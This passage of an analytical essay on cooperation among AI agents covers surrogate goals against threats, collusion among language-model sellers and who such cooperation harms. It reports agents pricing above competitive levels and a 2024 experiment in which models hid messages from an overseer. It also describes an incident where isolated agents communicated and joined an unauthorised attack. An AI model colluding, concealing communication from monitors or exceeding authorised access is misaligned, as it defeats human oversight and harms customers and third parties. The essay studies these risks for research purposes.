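With these illustrative numbers, an owner would stop at a saving of about 40 points and leave 8% of threats aimed at the real target. If the victims are third parties whom the owner cares about only a little, the owner would stop even earlier, although further deflection would benefit the victims.

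In the table, the number of threats is fixed. If deflection were perfect and concessions stayed the same, the owner would lose 120 points per threat instead of 220, so it would be worse off only if threats became more than 1.8 times as frequent. With 92% deflection, the victims of carried-out threats would be worse off only if threats became more than 12 times as frequent. However, every successful threat also gives the threatener resources, and Baumann warns that a malicious agent could become more powerful this way.

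Owners may also become more demanding, which the Center on Long-Term Risk compares to the moral hazard of insurance. An agent that expects conflict to do little harm may demand 60% of a disputed resource when it would otherwise have asked for 50%. Its opponents would then have reason to reject the whole arrangement. Giving the agent its surrogate goal before it sets its demands might prevent this. The agent would then want to avoid the surrogate harm as much as a real one, and so have no reason to raise its demands.

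### Never giving in

A simpler defence is to build an agent that never gives in to threats. If every threatener knows this, nobody has anything to gain by threatening it, so the owner neither makes concessions nor suffers the 500 points of harm. This protects the owner better than a surrogate goal, which still leaves the owner making concessions.

But the policy is expensive when it fails. Some threateners won't believe it, and others may have bound themselves to carry out their threats before they learned of it. The agent now refuses all of the remaining threats instead of one in five. Per threat that it would otherwise have faced, the owner loses

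500f

where f is the fraction of threats that threateners still make and carry out. This is less than the 120 points lost with a perfect surrogate goal only if f is below 24%. For the victims, the policy is better than doing nothing only if it prevents more than 80% of threats.

A policy that makes threateners worse off may also provoke retaliation. Baumann points out that threateners would have a reason to punish agents for adopting it, and that this punishment would target what the agents really care about. He doesn't regard this objection as decisive. A surrogate goal that leaves threateners as well off as before gives them no reason to retaliate.

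The two defences can also work together. An agent could refuse every real threat but still yield to surrogate threats as often as before. The threatener would then lose 100 points by making a real threat and gain an average of 100 by making a surrogate one, a much stronger incentive to switch than a difference of a few percentage points. But if a threatener didn't understand or believe in the arrangement, each of its threats would end in the full 500 points of harm. Baumann suggests introducing the surrogate goal before any tougher policy, so that the goal is already in place to deflect whatever punishment the policy brings.

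## Could better cooperation among AI systems make matters worse?

A method for promoting cooperation can do harm even when it works as intended. Two agents can cooperate at someone else's expense. The skills that help agents reach a deal can also help them make threats, and an authority strong enough to enforce cooperation could abuse its power.

### Collusion

Besides conflict, Hammond and colleagues describe two ways groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In collusion, AI systems cooperate when people don't want them to. In law and economics, "collusion" usually means secret cooperation that harms others, but AI systems may collude without anyone intending it, because they benefit from it.

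Rival sellers are the standard example. They face a Prisoner's Dilemma, because both earn more if both keep prices high, but each can win customers by charging less. Their customers benefit as long as the sellers fail to cooperate.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play the sellers. Most were based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. After every round, each seller received its own price, sales and profit, but it was not told how demand depended on prices. The researchers made a seller patient or impatient by instructing it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period. The competitive level in the table is the Nash equilibrium price when the sellers compete for only one round.

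| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two impatient | about 0% |
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| Two patient, one a larger model than the other | 21% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

Patience and data matter for the same reasons as in any repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Take payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose that a seller notices a rival's price cut with probability ρ and then charges the low price forever. A cut gains 1 point now but risks 2 points in every later round. It doesn't pay if

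δ ≥ 1 / (1 + 2ρ)

where δ is the value of a point in the next round relative to a point now. If the rival notices every cut, δ has to be only a third. If sales fluctuate so much that the rival notices a quarter of them, δ has to be two-thirds.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile because real sellers differ in many ways, but this is only partly reassuring. They describe the Q-learning program as disrupting collusion, yet customers in that market still paid 8% more than the competitive price. A difference in model size didn't help customers either, since the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it.

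The results also depend on how a company sets up its agent. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical products, where competition should push prices down almost to cost. Most ordinary learning algorithms did reach such prices, though some needed millions of rounds. Language models that saw both sides' full price history and set one price each round could keep prices high. When the models instead received summaries and set a range of possible prices every 25 or 50 rounds, copies playing each other moved towards the competitive price. A regulator that inspected only the models and their instructions could miss this difference.

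There is also some evidence from real markets, in a study of German petrol stations cited by Hammond and colleagues. Many of the stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017, and margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. According to Keppo and colleagues, margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted algorithms. That fits collusion better than it fits good demand forecasting, which would have benefited a station even if its competitors had not adopted algorithms.

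Collusion against overseers could be more dangerous than high prices. Many proposals for AI safety use one AI system to check or criticise another, so they fail if the two cooperate. In a 2024 experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, one model had to hide a message in ordinary text so that a second model could read it but an equally capable overseer wouldn't notice. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while the much older GPT-2 couldn't do it. The models were told to hide messages, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would do so without instructions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review of an incident at OpenAI, reports that about 1,200 agents that the company meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined an unauthorised attack on another company.

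These risks do not make research on cooperation a mistake. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that preventing cooperation raises many of the same questions as promoting it, such as when learning systems will cooperate. The pricing experiments suggest that limiting what rival sellers can see of each other's data and keeping their algorithms diverse may help prevent collusion. An overseer could also reword every message between two agents, which may destroy hidden content, although Hammond and colleagues warn that closely related hidden patterns have survived rewording.

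However, this advice is hard to reconcile with the advice for preventing conflict. Baumann wants agents' intentions to be as transparent as possible, because agents that understand each other find it easier to cooperate. A regulator doesn't want that transparency between competing sellers. A partial solution is to let the regulator inspect all the agents without letting the sellers inspect one another's.

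### Those left out

Collusion usually harms outsiders more than it benefits the agents. Suppose 100 customers buy a product at 100, 80 of them would still buy it at 122, and each unit costs 90 to make. If the sellers raise the price to 122, their total profit rises by 1,560. The 80 remaining customers pay 1,760 more, and the 20 who stop buying lose about 220 in value if their willingness to pay is spread evenly between the two prices. Customers therefore lose about 1,980 in total.

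A planner can cause this kind of harm without any collusion. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each of two agents 3 points but takes 10 points from a bystander, while mutual defection gives each agent 1 point and harms nobody. A planner that adds up only the agents' rewards gets 6 for cooperation and 2 for defection, so it gives them extra reward for cooperating. With the bystander's loss included, the total is −4 for cooperation and still 2 for defection, so the planner should not have intervened.

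Giving the bystander some weight may not be enough. If the planner multiplies the bystander's loss by w, cooperation is worth 6 − 10w, which falls below 2 only when w exceeds 0.4. A planner that gave the bystander a third as much weight as each player would still promote cooperation.

One remedy is to make the bystander a party to the deal, with the right to refuse it. The agents gain 4 points in total by moving from defection to cooperation, so they couldn't compensate the bystander for its loss of 10, and there would be no deal. If its loss were only 3, the agents could give it 3 points and keep 1, and the deal would go ahead. The planner wouldn't have to weigh one party against another, but someone would have to represent bystanders who can't bargain, such as animals and people not yet born.

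Dafoe and colleagues recognise that cooperation can harm outsiders. Their examples include criminals who use reputation systems on hidden websites to trust one another, and countries whose growing unity endangers their rivals. They nevertheless hypothesise that large and widely shared gains in the ability to cooperate usually do more good than harm. They argue that cooperation benefits the cooperators directly, whereas harm to outsiders is a side effect that doesn't always occur. They also argue from history that larger cooperative structures, from many-celled organisms to modern states, seem to have been more effective than smaller parasitic ones.

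Much of this argument depends on better bargaining skills being "widely shared". Customers with capable AI assistants might be able to resist capable sellers, though even this isn't certain. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research in which online platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of AI shopping assistants, so shoppers lost out even though nobody had made an agreement. Animals can't acquire better bargaining skills. The meat industry depends on close cooperation between breeders, feed producers and shops, and the success of that cooperation is part of why animals suffer so much. The historical argument shows which groups grew, but not how they treated outsiders.

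Peace between AI systems would remove only some of the causes of severe suffering. Two systems might avoid a war by dividing resources, and then each use its share in ways that make animals or sentient software suffer. If a war would have stopped both systems from doing this, the agreement could lead to more suffering, though a war would bring its own dangers.

Counting suffering would change the planner's objective. Rewards in these experiments measure how well agents meet their objectives, and Hammond and colleagues note that they use "welfare" in the same sense, not to mean wellbeing. An agent with a reward of 3 may feel nothing, and then its success matters only to the people it serves. If the bystander's points in the example measured suffering, a planner that counted only suffering would count a loss of 10 and no gain to offset it. But it would also favour a world with no sentient beings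 over a happy one that contained any suffering, even a headache. Most people would want to count both good and bad experiences, but they disagree about how much extra weight to give suffering.

Adding up rewards can mislead even when only the players are counted. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma by ten doesn't change that player's incentives, but it makes mutual cooperation worth 30 + 3 = 33 in total and letting that player exploit the other worth 40 + 0 = 40, so the planner would favor exploitation. A developer could gain the same advantage by giving its agent larger rewards or by running many copies of it.

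Baumann mentions the Nash bargaining solution as an alternative. It avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the units of the players' payoffs, but, like the sum, it leaves out the bystander.

The result depends on who chooses the measure. In the experiments, the researchers choose it. A company running a marketplace might put its own income first. Baumann compares the planner to a government, which has to consider its voters but has less reason to consider foreigners and animals, since they don't vote. A planner whose measure includes suffering also needs a way to estimate it in beings that can't describe it, and any error in the estimate will distort what the agents learn.

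### Skills that also help with coercion

Dafoe and colleagues discuss several abilities that serve agents in both cooperation and coercion:

| Ability | In cooperation | In coercion |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding others | Finding a deal they will accept | Finding their weaknesses |
| Communicating | Sending messages that others can believe | Deceiving them convincingly |
| Making commitments | Credible promises | Credible threats |
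| Designing institutions | Rules that benefit the members | Rules that secure obedience or serve a few |

Opponent shaping is the clearest experimental example of an ability that serves both cooperation and coercion, since the same method taught some agents to reciprocate and others to extort. Removing only the coercive side of such abilities would be hard because punishment often holds cooperation together, as it does in contracts. Hammond and colleagues note that commitments can also protect an agent from threats, as when a government refuses to negotiate with terrorists. Competition between groups has been one of the main ways cooperative skills developed, so an agent trained through such competition would probably learn to fight as well as to cooperate.

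Dafoe and colleagues reply that gains in coercion tend to cancel out if both sides make them. If two chess players train equally hard, for example, the same one still usually wins. But gains in cooperation add up, and each side benefits from helping the other cooperate better. They admit that the argument is weaker for abilities that destroy things than for those that only transfer wealth, but they think deterrence would often keep destructive abilities in check, as it has with nuclear weapons.

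The chess comparison fails if the players don't train equally, as the shaping experiments showed. Deterrence also offers little reassurance about rare disasters, because several decades without nuclear war are consistent with a small yearly risk that would add up to a serious one over a few centuries.

A more practical reply from Dafoe and colleagues is to favour skills that help cooperation more than coercion. One candidate is cheap talk, meaning messages that take no resources to send and bind nobody. An agent can ignore them if listening doesn't benefit it. Other candidates are trusted mediators, reputation systems, norms against lying, and hardware that can prove what a system observed. Dafoe and colleagues also suggest that joint commitments, such as contracts, may be safer than unilateral ones, and propose tests of how inclined an agent is to coerce others.

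The distinction between joint and one-sided commitments looks sound for threats. Nobody signs a contract whose only effect is to threaten them, whereas a one-sided commitment can force the other side to choose between giving in and disaster. But a joint commitment can still harm people who didn't agree to it, as an enforceable agreement to keep prices high would. Developers who followed this advice would reduce the danger of extortion but make cartels more stable.

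Cheap talk is safe only for an agent that can tell when to ignore it. In Trust-and-Split, GPT-OSS-120B accepted a smaller model's false claim about the rules. Whether a skill favours cooperation depends partly on how evenly it is spread among the agents, so researchers would need to test agents of unequal ability together.

### The power to reward and punish

The "policing AIs" that Baumann imagines in *Mechanism design for AI* could be centralised or decentralised. Either way, they would need the power to reward and punish agents that might themselves be very capable.

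An agent can gain by taking control of a central authority. Suppose a planner fines players 1.5 points for defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and both players cooperate. If player 1 then takes control of the planner and exempts itself from the fine, it can defect and get 4 points instead of 3. Player 2 still does best to cooperate, because it gets 0 that way and 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 if it defects. The fine used to protect player 2, but now it makes accepting exploitation player 2's best option. Without a planner, player 2 could have defected and received 1.

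An honest planner can also do harm by making mistakes. Suppose it misreads each action with probability e and fines what it takes for defection by F points. Defecting then raises a player's expected fine by F(1 − 2e), which has to exceed 1 to make cooperation worthwhile. At the smallest fine that works, a player that always cooperates loses

e / (1 − 2e)

points per round to mistaken fines. This is 0.125 points if the planner is wrong 10% of the time. If it is wrong 40% of the time, the loss is 2 points, and a player gets no more from mutual cooperation than it would have got from mutual defection.

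The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that managed their own fisheries, irrigation systems and other shared resources, and she discussed this work in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009). Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) set out eight principles that lasting arrangements of this kind tend to share. The Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles* adds that failed cases usually lack them.

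Several of these principles address capture and error. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* explains that most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. The monitors are either users or at least partly accountable to the users, which makes it harder for one party to take over enforcement. Sanctions are graduated according to the seriousness and circumstances of the offence.

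Graduated sanctions also limit the damage from mistakes. Suppose a monitor wrongly accuses a cooperator in 5% of rounds and catches a defector in 90%. Over ten rounds, about 40% of constant cooperators face at least one accusation, but only about 1% face three or more, while a constant defector almost certainly does. If the monitor saves heavy penalties for the third accusation, they will fall almost entirely on defectors.

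These findings apply only partly to AI agents. Fishers who share a village can't easily leave and come back under another name, but a company can replace a punished agent with a new copy that has a clean record. Penalties would therefore have to apply to the agent's owner, and someone would have to identify that owner. The communities Ostrom studied also had years to adjust their rules, while AI agents may interact thousands of times before anybody looks at the results.

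In an interview quoted in Mongabay's *Can Elinor Ostrom’s revolutionary ideas halt climate change, improve people’s livelihoods* (2014), Ostrom said that people cooperate readily when they trust each other and their officials, but otherwise respond only to an immediate threat of force. A simple learner doesn't need trust, because it responds to a fine no matter who imposes it. But trust still matters for the companies and governments that own the agents, because they can refuse to join the system or withdraw from it.

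Her principles also protect the users of a resource rather than outsiders. A stable cartel could satisfy many of these principles by having clear membership, shared rules, mutual monitoring and mild punishment for a first price cut. Even a well-run local institution still needs someone outside it to represent those it affects.

Decentralised policing can't be taken over by capturing a single institution. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) suggests that cooperating AI systems could jointly restrain a system that tried to seize power. But systems that can act together against a dangerous system could also do so against a harmless one, or against human overseers. Agents may also be unwilling to punish others when doing so would leave them worse off, or may overestimate the harm they have suffered and start feuds. A mixed arrangement seems more promising, in which many monitors can report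 an offence or impose small penalties, while heavy penalties require the agreement of several independent bodies, including some that represent outsiders. It would be slower than a single planner, which is a disadvantage if a conflict between AI systems escalates within minutes.

### Which interventions are most exposed?

These objections apply most strongly to a central planner with the power to fine agents, because its effects depend on who controls it and whose welfare it counts. They also apply strongly to opponent shaping, which an agent can use to extort weaker learners. Contracts and mediators are less useful for coercion if every party has to consent, but they could stabilise a cartel. Safe Pareto improvements have a similar weakness, because they guarantee only that the parties are no worse off. Two companies that use one to avoid a price war may gain at their customers' expense.

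The interventions least likely to make matters worse reduce the harm of a conflict without giving any agent more power over others. They include training that avoids making agents spiteful, punishment in proportion to the offence, and surrogate goals that redirect threats away from beings that can suffer. Surrogate goals are somewhat riskier than the other two because they may encourage more threats and still let the threatener keep whatever it extorts.
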